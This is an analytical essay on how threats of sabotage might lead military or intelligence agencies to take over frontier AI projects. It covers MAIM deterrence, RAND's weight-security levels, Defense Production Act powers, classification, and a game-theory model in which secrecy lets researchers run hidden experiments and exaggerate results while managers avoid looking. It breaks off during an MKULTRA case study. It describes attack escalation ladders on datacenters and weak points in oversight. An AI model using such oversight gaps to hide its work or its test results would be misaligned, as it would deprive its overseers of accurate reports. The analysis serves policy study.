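# Military and intelligence takeover of AI projects that face threats of attack

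## What a state takeover of AI development means

Private companies build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. A state takeover is any arrangement in which military or intelligence agencies, rather than the developer, decide how to build frontier AI, who may see it and what anyone may say about it. The company may keep its name, shareholders and offices, since the definition depends on who makes these decisions, regardless of who owns the property.

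The prospect of a state takeover arises mainly from the rivalry between the United States and China. A government that saw a rival country's AI projects as a threat to its survival might try to wreck them. Facing such an attack, the rival's government might move its leading projects into a classified state program, where agencies may share details of the work only with people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their task.

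### Sabotage, theft and misuse

Discussions of AI security often conflate sabotage, theft and misuse. Sabotage is an attack meant to stop or damage a project, by cyber, insider or physical means. Theft is the copying of a project's methods or its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it. Misuse is harm done with a model, whether the user stole it, bought access to it or downloaded it for free. A developer whose weights are copied still has a working model but gains a competitor, whereas sabotage may ruin a training run.

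Defences against one danger can be useless against another. Strict control of a model's weights makes them harder to steal but does not protect a cooling plant within range of a missile. Withholding a model from the public reduces misuse but leaves the project just as exposed to attack. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, for instance, treats Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software as a precedent for state control. Anthropic was worried that people might misuse the model's ability to find software flaws.

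The best-known argument about sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state which sees a rival racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, has reason to disable the project, because its own survival is at risk whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. The attacks would begin with espionage and could escalate to covert tampering with training data, weights or chips, then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally to strikes on datacenters. They write that no one can currently protect an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles,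 and that building one underground takes three to five times as long. The expectation of sabotage should therefore deter a state from bidding for dominance, much as the certainty of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike.

Even this account blurs the line between theft and sabotage, since Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an escalation ladder puts stolen weights on the same rung as covert attacks on training runs. They treat misuse separately, as a problem of terrorists and other rogue actors that calls for controls on chips and weights. Theft and sabotage overlap in practice because a saboteur usually has to spy first to know what to hit, and an insider who can copy the weights may also be able to corrupt them. Secrecy and staff vetting would therefore help against the lower rungs of the ladder, but much less against a strike on a large building that satellites can see. So if a government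 tightens security after a theft, that is only weak evidence of how it would respond to a threat of sabotage.

### The degrees of state control

A state can take over AI development by degrees, although the word "nationalization" suggests a single act. The Cairo Review calls formal seizure "only the outer edge of a broader continuum." *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might come to control AI companies, predicts that officials will use one policy tool after another as security concerns grow, and fully nationalize the companies only as a last resort. Six degrees of state control cover most of this range.

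| Degree | Who decides on training | Who decides on access | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and voluntary testing | The developer | The developer, which may let officials in early | The developer |
| Imposed security rules | The developer, within the rules | The developer, subject to rules on staff, storage and release | The developer, except for weights and details that the rules cover |
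| Classified contracts | The developer for commercial models, the agency for work it commissions | The agency, for the classified part | The agency, for the classified part |
| Compulsion by law | The developer, unless courts uphold an order to retrain | The government, which can go first and perhaps set its own terms | The developer, unless the work becomes classified |
| One government-run project | The project's leaders | The project's leaders | The project's leaders, under classification rules |
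| Outright ownership | Whoever the state puts in charge | Whoever the state puts in charge | Whoever the state puts in charge |

The United States already has voluntary testing of AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian government body, tests models by agreement with their developers, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites companies to give the government access up to 30 days before release. Developers can legally decline, but it is less clear how free they are to do so in practice. The Cairo Review relays reports that several AI executives think the government now expects early access and constant consultation around major launches.

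Under mandatory security rules, the government might require background checks, prescribe how a company stores its model weights, demand reports on large training runs or hold back certain releases. The main reason for such rules is to prevent theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. These rules do not amount to a takeover because the developer still chooses what to build, though intelligence agencies may have a large part in writing the rules and checking compliance.

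Under classified contracts, agencies begin to make some decisions themselves. A developer might install its model on a secret network or assign cleared staff to adapt it to an agency's needs. The developer can still bargain over terms. Anthropic, for example, brought its Claude models into classified settings while refusing to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. But the agency controls who sees the classified work and what they may say about it. If a company's most capable model existed only within that classified work, the agencies would have most of the control a takeover would give them, without buying shares in the company or giving it orders. The Cairo Review predicts that the American system will settle near this point, with private owners, classified interfaces, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

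A government that can compel AI developers no longer has to bargain with them, at least on paper. The main American law for doing this is the Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts still in force: Title I lets the president require firms to accept government contracts and prioritize them, Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and various other powers. The Biden administration used Title VII to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order since rescinded. Title I gives the government far more power, and how far that power extends to AI depends on what the government demands.

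Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that an order moving the government to the front of the queue for an existing product is routine. The harder cases concern the Act's powers to compel new contracts and to allocate goods and services on conditions that the president chooses. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. If the Pentagon wants a model without the developer's contractual limits on its use, the government can argue that it is asking for the same model, with the same weights, on different terms of sale. The developer can answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no other version. Rozenshtein considers the point contested but says the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

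An order to retrain the model to remove its built-in restraints looks much more like a demand for a new product. Federal regulations let firms reject priority orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, and the Supreme Court has been wary of agencies that claim vast powers based on ambiguous wording. Forced retraining would also raise unresolved free-speech questions. The Defense Production Act therefore gives the government a much stronger claim to access than to control over training.

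A credible threat to use the act may be enough to change a company's behaviour. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court for such a threat to work. Days later, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea and designated the company a supply-chain risk instead.

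The act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the text of a stopgap funding bill, set the next expiry date at December 11, 2026, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap became law in early September. A separate bill, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would limit the priority powers of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so this restraint is looser than it sounds. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let that power expire in 1953. The government can still use the act to direct a company's output, but not to take the company.

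A single government-run project would go further and put the leading work under officials' direct command. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that such a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every area of cognition, might not require literal nationalization, since the government could compel contracts under the DPA and take so many AI chips that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. It is debatable whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund an AGI program modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea because satellites could easily spot the site and a rival could attack it before it succeeded. If they are right, a government project could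 provoke the sabotage that its supporters hope to withstand, so finding threats and takeovers together would not show that the threats came first.

Outright ownership comes last because it is the most drastic step legally, though it does not necessarily bring the most control over daily work. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes every form of public ownership, cites reports that senior Trump administration officials held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. A treasury that held half the stock could leave every technical decision to the existing managers, while an intelligence agency could control a classified project in detail without holding any stock. By the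 same reasoning, a government-run project under a civilian department would not count as a military or intelligence takeover, although it might adopt much of the same secrecy.

China is hard to place on this scale. The Cairo Review prefers the term "state steering" for its system, in which Beijing can influence private companies through model registration, procurement, party channels and the allocation of computing power, and so has less need to seize them. It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies have been deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American agencies already use models from American companies. China may therefore control its developers more tightly in general, even though American developers may have closer ties to their country's armed forces.

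### How classified work runs

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, set the basic American rules for classifying information. Officials may classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Research that a company funds and conducts for itself is normally not covered unless it comes under a government contract or project, though separate laws on nuclear weapons and secret patents make exceptions.

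People who want access first need a clearance. Investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and past conduct, often for months, and an agency then decides whether to grant the clearance. The United States reserves clearances for its citizens, with narrow exceptions. This restriction would matter a good deal to an American superintelligence project, where Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a large fraction of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

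To read a classified document, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know, which means that the information is necessary for an official task. For the most sensitive material, agencies add compartments, each with its own list of members, so two people with Top Secret clearances may not be allowed to discuss their work with each other. Dividing secret work so that each person sees only what their task requires is called compartmentalization. It limits what any one spy can steal or saboteur can damage. In an AI project, it could also prevent the engineers who train a model from seeing the results of tests for deceptive behaviour, or the testers from learning what went into the training data.

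The work takes place in secure facilities. Staff enter through controlled doors, leave their phones outside and use networks with no connection to the public internet. Outside evaluators cannot examine a model there unless they too have clearances and a sponsor who says they need to know. Staff also sign nondisclosure agreements that still bind them after they leave the job, and many must submit later writings for official review before publication. Staff who break the rules can lose their clearance, and usually their job with it. The Espionage Act of 1917 also allows prison terms of up to ten years for unauthorised disclosure of national defence information.

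Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to avoid embarrassment, but an outsider who suspects they have done so cannot check directly.

### The two links

The worry about attack threats and takeovers depends on two causal links. The first is that governments take control of AI projects because they fear sabotage, and would not have done so anyway. But governments have plenty of other reasons to take control. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards classified integration or seizure: a model with dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The list does not include an attack on an American project, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was about how the armed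 forces might use Claude. Counting every new government control as a response to sabotage would therefore exaggerate the link. The public record could also understate it, because governments rarely publish what they know about a rival's plans to attack.

The second link is the effect of a takeover on how carefully people develop the technology. Careful development means, at a minimum, that a project tests its models before it expands their powers, that bad results reach the people in charge, and that those people are willing to delay or stop. Classification reduces scrutiny by people the project does not employ or command, such as legislators, auditors, academics, journalists and evaluators. But well-run military and intelligence programs have security discipline, which includes habits of vetting, written procedure, inspection and personal accountability that few young technology companies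 can match. Whether a takeover makes development more careful overall may depend on how the project is designed. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project is desirable, but warns that a careless one could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. The safeguards Hastings-Woodhouse proposes include a dissent channel through which staff can officially object to a decision without going to the public.

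A government that takes over its AI projects in alarm, with a rival close behind, has less time to build good procedures than one that plans the takeover over several years. Evidence from a program with decades of practice could therefore make an emergency takeover look safer than it would be.

No state has completed a takeover of frontier AI. The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization," and Ackerman (2026) was still calling for that step at the end of October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. The evidence is therefore indirect and consists of theories about how states and secret organisations behave, the history of older weapons programs, existing law, the partial moves that agencies have made since 2025, and the scenarios and judgments of experts. A real takeover might not improve this evidence quickly, since the agencies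 in charge could classify the safety record along with the models.

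## Theory: whether attack threats push governments to take control

The theoretical case for expecting takeovers rests on three claims. The strongest state attackers can beat any company's defences. Some of the protection that might stop them is available only from a government. A government that supplies this protection will want to decide who works on the project and what they may reveal, and so it ends up in control. The first claim has good support, the second has less, and the third has the least. Most of the support comes from work on theft rather than sabotage.

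### From defence to control

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what attackers can do. RAND interviewed 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with guns. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

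| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Tight limits on access to weights, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
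| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for the most secret government files, eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top ones. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Government help does not guarantee security. RAND's examples of well-defended organisations that suffered severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies and Iran's state-run nuclear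 program, which the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged.

The RAND levels cover only the theft of weights, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also covers sabotage. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies, and is meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, who may want to acquire a rival's AI or prevent the rival from having it.

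Thiergart and colleagues copy the government's security methods but try to keep the government out. Their building rules come from the standards for secure intelligence facilities, but the company's own security chief certifies the building. A private vetting system with five tiers replaces official clearances. They call this the strongest vetting that private firms can feasibly run, but leave open whether it is strong enough. If it is not, they suggest that companies might turn to classified contracts, information sharing with the government or new legislation.

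These options would give the government very different amounts of power. An agency that warns a company about a suspicious applicant gains little. A classified contract gives an agency control over access and publication, two of the three decisions that define a takeover. The third decision is how to build the AI, and an agency does not need to control that to guard it. It would need another reason to want that power, though controlling access might help it gain it.

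The government's role in defending against sabotage depends on the type of attack. Only a state can provide missile defences or credibly threaten to retaliate for a strike on a datacenter, but it can do both without any say in what happens inside the datacenter. Thiergart and colleagues consider reliably detecting poisoned training data an unsolved research problem, so a government has no existing defence to offer against it. The government's advantage is probably greatest against spies, compromised insiders and tampered hardware, which also give it the most reason to vet people and inspect their work.

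Even then, a government may not need to control the whole company. For *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) interviewed Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, who thought that an AI version of the Manhattan Project would need SL5, but that its rules would apply only to the small groups working directly with the frontier model's weights. Most of a lab's work does not require reading the full weights. A government could therefore guard the weights and the people who handle them, and leave the rest of the company much as it was.

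*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Nevo co-authored, considers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can give it away in a brief conversation. Protecting it from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication, some of which might need government support. These rules would cover far more staff than rules to protect model weights, so a government has a stronger case for broad control if it also fears the theft of ideas.

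### The calls for a national project

The best-known prediction of a takeover is "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher dismissed by OpenAI over an alleged leak. "The Project" forecast some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers in a secure location. Aschenbrenner thought the companies might merge more or less voluntarily and have a relationship with the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

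Aschenbrenner argued that security alone was enough to make a government project necessary, and he expected the discovery of Chinese infiltration to be a major part of the trigger. But by infiltration he mainly meant espionage. He mentioned sabotage only briefly, as one of the threats datacenters would need protection from. He also gave several other reasons for a government project, including that private chief executives should not command such a powerful technology and that startups could not be trusted to make it safe.

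Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission emphasized competition instead. It proposed a Manhattan-style program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse. A government that took this advice would be trying to win a race, and might well do so even if nobody had threatened its datacenters.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) comes closer to an argument from sabotage. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. National security professionals told them it was a very real possibility that, when an American lab came close to superintelligence, China would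 copy what it needed and then quietly sabotage the lab while Chinese companies finished the work. The theft makes sabotage more valuable because it gives the attacker a version of the project to complete.

Harris and Harris also suggest that companies lack the incentive to defend themselves. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders expected only a minor penalty for poor security, whereas improving it might make them lose their lead. If so, the government has a reason to step in, though large fines might change the companies' behaviour without a takeover. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence because it comes from anonymous interviews and the published text has redactions. Harris and Harris do not think that government control would solve the problem by itself, and they warn that a national project built with today's supply chain could contain compromised Chinese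 components from the start.

These proposals have not produced a national project. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since its deadline has not passed, but public debate has turned to other reasons for state control. Ackerman argues for nationalization because he thinks oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote in June 2026 that every major technological revolution brings calls for state control, justified by safety, security, jobs or the sharing of wealth.

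History offers another reason for doubt. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* points out that armed forces depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet governments have mostly bought these rather than nationalizing the producers, because nationalization was costly and they could keep military secrets without it. Military importance is evidently not enough to cause a takeover. These examples are less useful for judging what a government would do if a rival threatened to destroy its leading projects. People who expect a takeover would also say that superintelligence has more in common with nuclear weapons than with steel.

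### How a takeover could provoke attacks

A government that takes over an AI project to protect it might make it a more tempting target. Davidson and Hadshar raise this possibility in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accept that a single project would probably be more secure than several private ones, because it would have more money, closer access to government expertise and fewer separate systems to defend. But it might also provoke attacks that are more serious and come earlier, before its defences are ready. China might speed up its own work or try to slow the American project by other means, such as a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

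Davidson and Hadshar do not know which effect would be larger. They think merging projects is more likely to keep weights away from weaker thieves, who would find the security too difficult, than from China, which has great skill and a strong motive. Sabotage by a rival state is similar, since the attacker is capable and the merger gives it more reason to act. Davidson and Hadshar describe their work as a rough research note and say they are not experts on how governments secure such projects. They tentatively think centralization would be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power.

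Hendrycks and colleagues are more confident that a state crash program would backfire. They argue that satellites could detect it, and that an open American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would give China the motive for sabotage that MAIM describes. They describe extreme escalation as the typical outcome. They also oppose fortifying datacenters, which they compare to the missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972 because those defences threatened to upset nuclear deterrence. Even rumours of a fortified project could alarm a rival into sabotaging the site during the years it took to build.

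*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also predicts that a US national project would alarm other countries, but adds that the government could halt a single project more easily than several. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says a national project may be the most secure option but is also a threatening one. It proposes an American-led partnership of allies, with security between that of a company and that of a state. No government has yet tested any of these predictions about how foreign leaders would react.

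### A worked illustration

Simple arithmetic can show how much provocation would cancel out the benefit of better security. Suppose that a country cares about the chance that a rival attacks its AI project, the chance that the attack succeeds, and the loss if it does. Multiplying the two chances gives the risk of a successful attack, and multiplying that by the loss gives the expected loss. A takeover is worthwhile on these grounds only if:

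(risk before takeover − risk after takeover) × loss > cost of takeover

Suppose, purely for illustration, that before the takeover the chance of an attack is 0.2 and its chance of success is 0.5, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.10. The takeover cuts the chance of success to 0.2 but doubles the chance of an attack to 0.4, so the chance of a successful attack falls slightly, to 0.08. If a successful attack would cause a loss of 100 units, the takeover reduces the expected loss by 2 units, and is a mistake if it causes more than 2 units of other losses.

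If the takeover instead raised the chance of an attack above 0.5, the risk would exceed 0.10 and the country would be worse off even if the takeover were free. A takeover that divides an attack's chance of success by 2.5 reduces the risk only if it multiplies the chance of an attack by less than 2.5. Merging the projects can also increase the loss from a successful attack. If it puts so many chips and researchers in one place that this loss rises to 125 units, the expected loss after the takeover is 0.08 × 125 = 10 units, the same as before.

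A takeover could have serious drawbacks, including delay, lost staff and any harm that secrecy does to safety work. Vetting might exclude many of the best recruits, since by some measures that Tschirhart and Stockton cite, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told them that top engineers would join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota.

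A government might attempt a takeover even if it doesn't make sense. Officials who forget that a takeover may provoke attacks would assume that the chance of an attack stays at 0.2. They would then expect a takeover to reduce the risk from 0.10 to 0.04, and would think it much more worthwhile than it is. Sabotage threats could therefore cause takeovers even if takeovers made sabotage more likely.

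### Would rivals attack, and would they know when?

An attack may be unlikely to begin with. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states can credibly threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. AI advances in small steps, none as unmistakable as a missile launch, so it is unclear when a rival should act. An attack might fail, and the victim could rebuild its datacenters or move its training elsewhere. An attack might also lead to war. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear exchange.

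If Wildeford and Delaney are right, governments have less to fear from sabotage and less reason to take over. But the alternative to MAIM that they outline could also lead towards state control. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack, harden its AI projects and hide their progress from rivals. It could threaten retaliation without any authority over the developers, but to hide their progress it would need to control what they published and what their employees said. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreements between the rivals.

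Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), worries that rivals will misjudge when to attack. Spies can count chips and datacenters, but better algorithms are harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised, partly because it had needed much less computing infrastructure than comparable American models. A government could miss a breakthrough this way, or it could mistake a national cloud-computing scheme for a bid for superintelligence and attack for no reason. If each side knows the other might make this mistake, each has some reason to strike first.

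Classification could make the problem worse. It would give a rival's spies less information about what to hit, but it would also remove the papers, product releases and professional contacts that might show the project to be harmless. The rival might hold back because it was unsure where to strike, or it might assume the worst about what it could not see and become more likely to attack. Theory alone cannot determine which reaction is more likely.

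Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM. In their view, fully automated AI research could serve as a red line, since most projections suggest that it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that a threat does not have to be precise. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. They add that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks against it.

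This is a good reason to expect states to prepare for sabotage, and discovering such preparations might be enough to frighten a government into action. It is a weaker reason to expect leaders to order a serious attack on a nuclear power. Deterrence by sabotage may not require the attacker to retaliate, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but the attacker still has to fear retaliation by the victim. Their reply also supports the argument about provocation. They write that if a state hardened its project and refused demands for transparency, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. A government that responded to threats by moving its AI work into a classified program would look much like such a state.

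### Protecting several private projects

A government that fears an attack can respond without taking over AI projects. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that it could provide strong security for several private projects or require the companies to arrange their own. Companies would have good reason to meet even a very demanding standard because they have so much money at stake. The government could also work through defence contracts and partnerships without merging the projects. Attack threats may well explain why a government would get more involved, without explaining why it should take control.

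The comparison also depends on whether the government worries more about theft or sabotage. If three projects each face an independent 0.1 chance of a successful attack, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. An attacker that wants to steal the technology may need only one success. An attacker that wants to stop the country from building superintelligence has to disable all three projects, which has a chance of only 0.001. Real attacks would not be independent, because the projects might share chip suppliers and power grids, and a determined rival would attack all of them. Even so, disabling all three would take a much larger campaign than disabling one. Hendrycks and colleagues put a large-scale attack on many datacenters at the top of their example escalation ladder, alongside threats to targets unrelated to AI.

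Fear of theft is therefore a reason to concentrate AI work, while fear of sabotage is a reason to spread it out. Security rules can bring these aims into conflict. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues confines each secure store of weights to a single facility and strictly limits the data that can leave it. They acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. The rule makes theft harder, but it could also leave a single building for a saboteur to target.

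Government protection for private projects could be better than a takeover even if it provided somewhat weaker security. In the earlier illustration, a takeover reduced the risk of a successful attack to 0.08. Suppose protection cut an attack's chance of success only to 0.3, but rivals found it less threatening than a takeover, so the chance of an attack rose only to 0.25. The risk would then be 0.075. However, the government would have to spread its experts across more sites, and the companies would still be racing one another. Officials who vetted staff and inspected buildings might also gradually extend their authority until the result was close to a takeover.

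Any of these arrangements would take time to set up. Thiergart and colleagues warn that secure buildings, specialised hardware and trained security staff require years of planning. A government that waited for a crisis could not supply them quickly, whoever ran the projects. It could much more quickly restrict who entered the labs and forbid employees to discuss their work. After a sudden threat, the state might therefore control people and information well before it could protect the projects effectively against sabotage.

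## Theory: how secrecy changes the care taken inside a project

The secrecy that a takeover brings affects how carefully people work, partly because it changes who takes the blame when something goes wrong. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) uses game theory to study this effect and to explain why secretive bodies such as the CIA have produced both radical inventions and shameful failures. Joseph and Poznansky argue that secrecy lets staff try ideas that nobody in charge would approve.

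External secrecy keeps information from foreign rivals, while internal secrecy keeps it from colleagues, overseers and even superiors. Agencies use internal secrecy, such as compartmentalization, to protect external secrecy, because information that few people hold is harder to leak or steal.

### The researcher and the manager

The game has two players. A researcher has an idea, and a manager decides whether their institution will deploy it. Neither knows how much the idea would help or harm the institution's goals. A pilot study would give them a rough indication and might also improve the idea.

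The researcher can drop the idea, ask permission to run the pilot, or run it in secret. If she asks, the manager can order the pilot or refuse it. If she runs it in secret, he learns of it only when she brings him the results. Either way, he makes the final decision on deployment. An open institution works the same way, except that the researcher cannot run the pilot in secret.

The pilot and the deployment each carry a political burden, such as the risk of scandal, dismissal, prosecution or a bad conscience. Whoever authorizes a step bears its full burden, k for the pilot and c for deployment, and the other player bears only a share of it, x. The manager therefore bears k if he orders the pilot, but only xk if the researcher runs it without telling him. He always authorizes deployment, so he bears c and she bears xc.

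| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| e0 | Expected effect of the idea before any research | 0 |
| λ | Chance that the pilot's results persuade the manager to deploy | 0.3 |
| e1 | Expected effect of the idea if the results do persuade him | 5 |
| θ | Improvement that the pilot makes to the idea | 0 |
| k | Cost of authorizing the pilot | 1 |
| c | Cost of authorizing deployment | 3 |
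| x | Share of a cost borne by the player who did not authorize the step | 0.2 |

The costs can differ between the players, so the paper writes k_D and c_D for the manager (the "decider") and k_R and c_R for the researcher. Lemma 1 gives the conditions under which an open institution neither researches nor deploys an idea:

e0 < k_D and λ < k_D / (e1 + θ − c_D)

The second condition means that the manager's expected gain from a successful pilot, λ(e1 + θ − c_D), is smaller than the cost of ordering the pilot. The first is meant to rule out deployment without a pilot, but the printed symbol appears to be a mistake. A manager who deploys an untested idea incurs the cost c_D, so the condition should be e0 < c_D, the inequality Joseph and Poznansky use in their proof.

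Proposition 1 says that secrecy makes innovation possible if both of those conditions hold and, in addition:

k_R / (e1 + θ − x·c_R) < λ

The researcher then runs the pilot in secret, and the manager deploys the idea only if the results are good enough. She will accept worse odds than he will because she bears only a share of the deployment cost.

The table's values illustrate this for players with identical preferences. In an open institution, the manager refuses the pilot because 0.3 is below 1/(5 − 3) = 0.5. Ordering it would give him an expected payoff of 0.3 × 2 − 1 = −0.4. In a secret institution, the researcher goes ahead because 0.3 is above 1/(5 − 0.6), or about 0.23. Her expected payoff is 0.3 × 4.4 − 1 = 0.32. The manager's is 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4, so he expects to gain from a pilot he would have refused to order.

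Here, subordinates and their superiors want exactly the same thing, so an AI project could not solve the problem just by hiring people who shared its leaders' values. Standard theories of delegation, by contrast, assume that subordinates hide their work because they want something their superiors do not.

Fear of a rival can also change the manager's decision directly. If alarm about a foreign project raised e1 from 5 to 7, the threshold for open research would fall to 1/(7 − 3) = 0.25, and he would order the pilot himself. An attack threat could therefore lead to riskier research even if nobody inside the project hid anything.

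### Why the manager does not look

A manager could presumably prevent secret research by checking what his staff were doing. Joseph and Poznansky test this by assuming he can check at no cost and with perfect accuracy. The pilot's cost k now varies from one project to another, and only the researcher knows it in advance. If the manager discovers a secret pilot, he can either shut it down or take responsibility for it and bear the full k.

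With the other values unchanged, the researcher asks permission when k is below 0.6, works in secret when it is between 0.6 and 1.32, and drops the idea when it is higher. The manager would therefore have to shut down any secret pilot he found, which would leave him with nothing. If he does not look, he expects to gain 0.6 minus a fifth of k, which is positive throughout the range where the researcher works in secret, so he chooses not to look. Proposition 2 states more generally that he chooses not to look as long as the expected cost of hidden research is below λ(e1 + θ − c_D)/x, which is 3 in this example.

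Better monitoring tools would not help much if their results went only to a manager who preferred not to know. Inspectors who gained nothing from the project's success would have less reason to ignore problems. Another remedy is to raise x, which makes ignorance a weaker excuse. In the original example, with k fixed at 1, secret research stops once x exceeds about 0.56, because the researcher then bears too much of the deployment cost.

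Joseph and Poznansky consider two reasons Congress might nevertheless keep x low. Legislators also want the inventions, and may accept some abuse to get them. They may fear that making managers ask more questions would let more people learn the secrets and help foreign spies steal them more easily.

Secrecy also makes it easier to lie. In another version of the model, only the researcher sees the pilot's results. With the example's values, she would want to deploy the idea if its expected effect were above 0.6, but the manager would want to deploy it only if the effect were at least 3. She therefore has a reason to exaggerate any result between the two. Joseph and Poznansky conclude that secret research needs "unscrupulous patriots", who worry little about the ethics of an experiment but a great deal about deploying something that will fail. The researcher would be fully honest only if her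 own deployment cost were c_D/x, which is 15 in the example, five times the manager's. An AI project that chose its staff this way might get truthful reports about whether a model worked, but the people running the experiments would be those least troubled by the risks of running them.

### Mind control and a spy satellite

The paper's first case is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control. In the early 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union and China had already found one. Richard Helms, a senior CIA official, later said the agency had felt a responsibility not to fall behind. In April 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge and exempted the project's initial $300,000 from financial controls. Gottlieb's team tested LSD on people who did not know they were taking it. In San Francisco, sex workers lured men to a safe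 house where CIA staff drugged and watched them.

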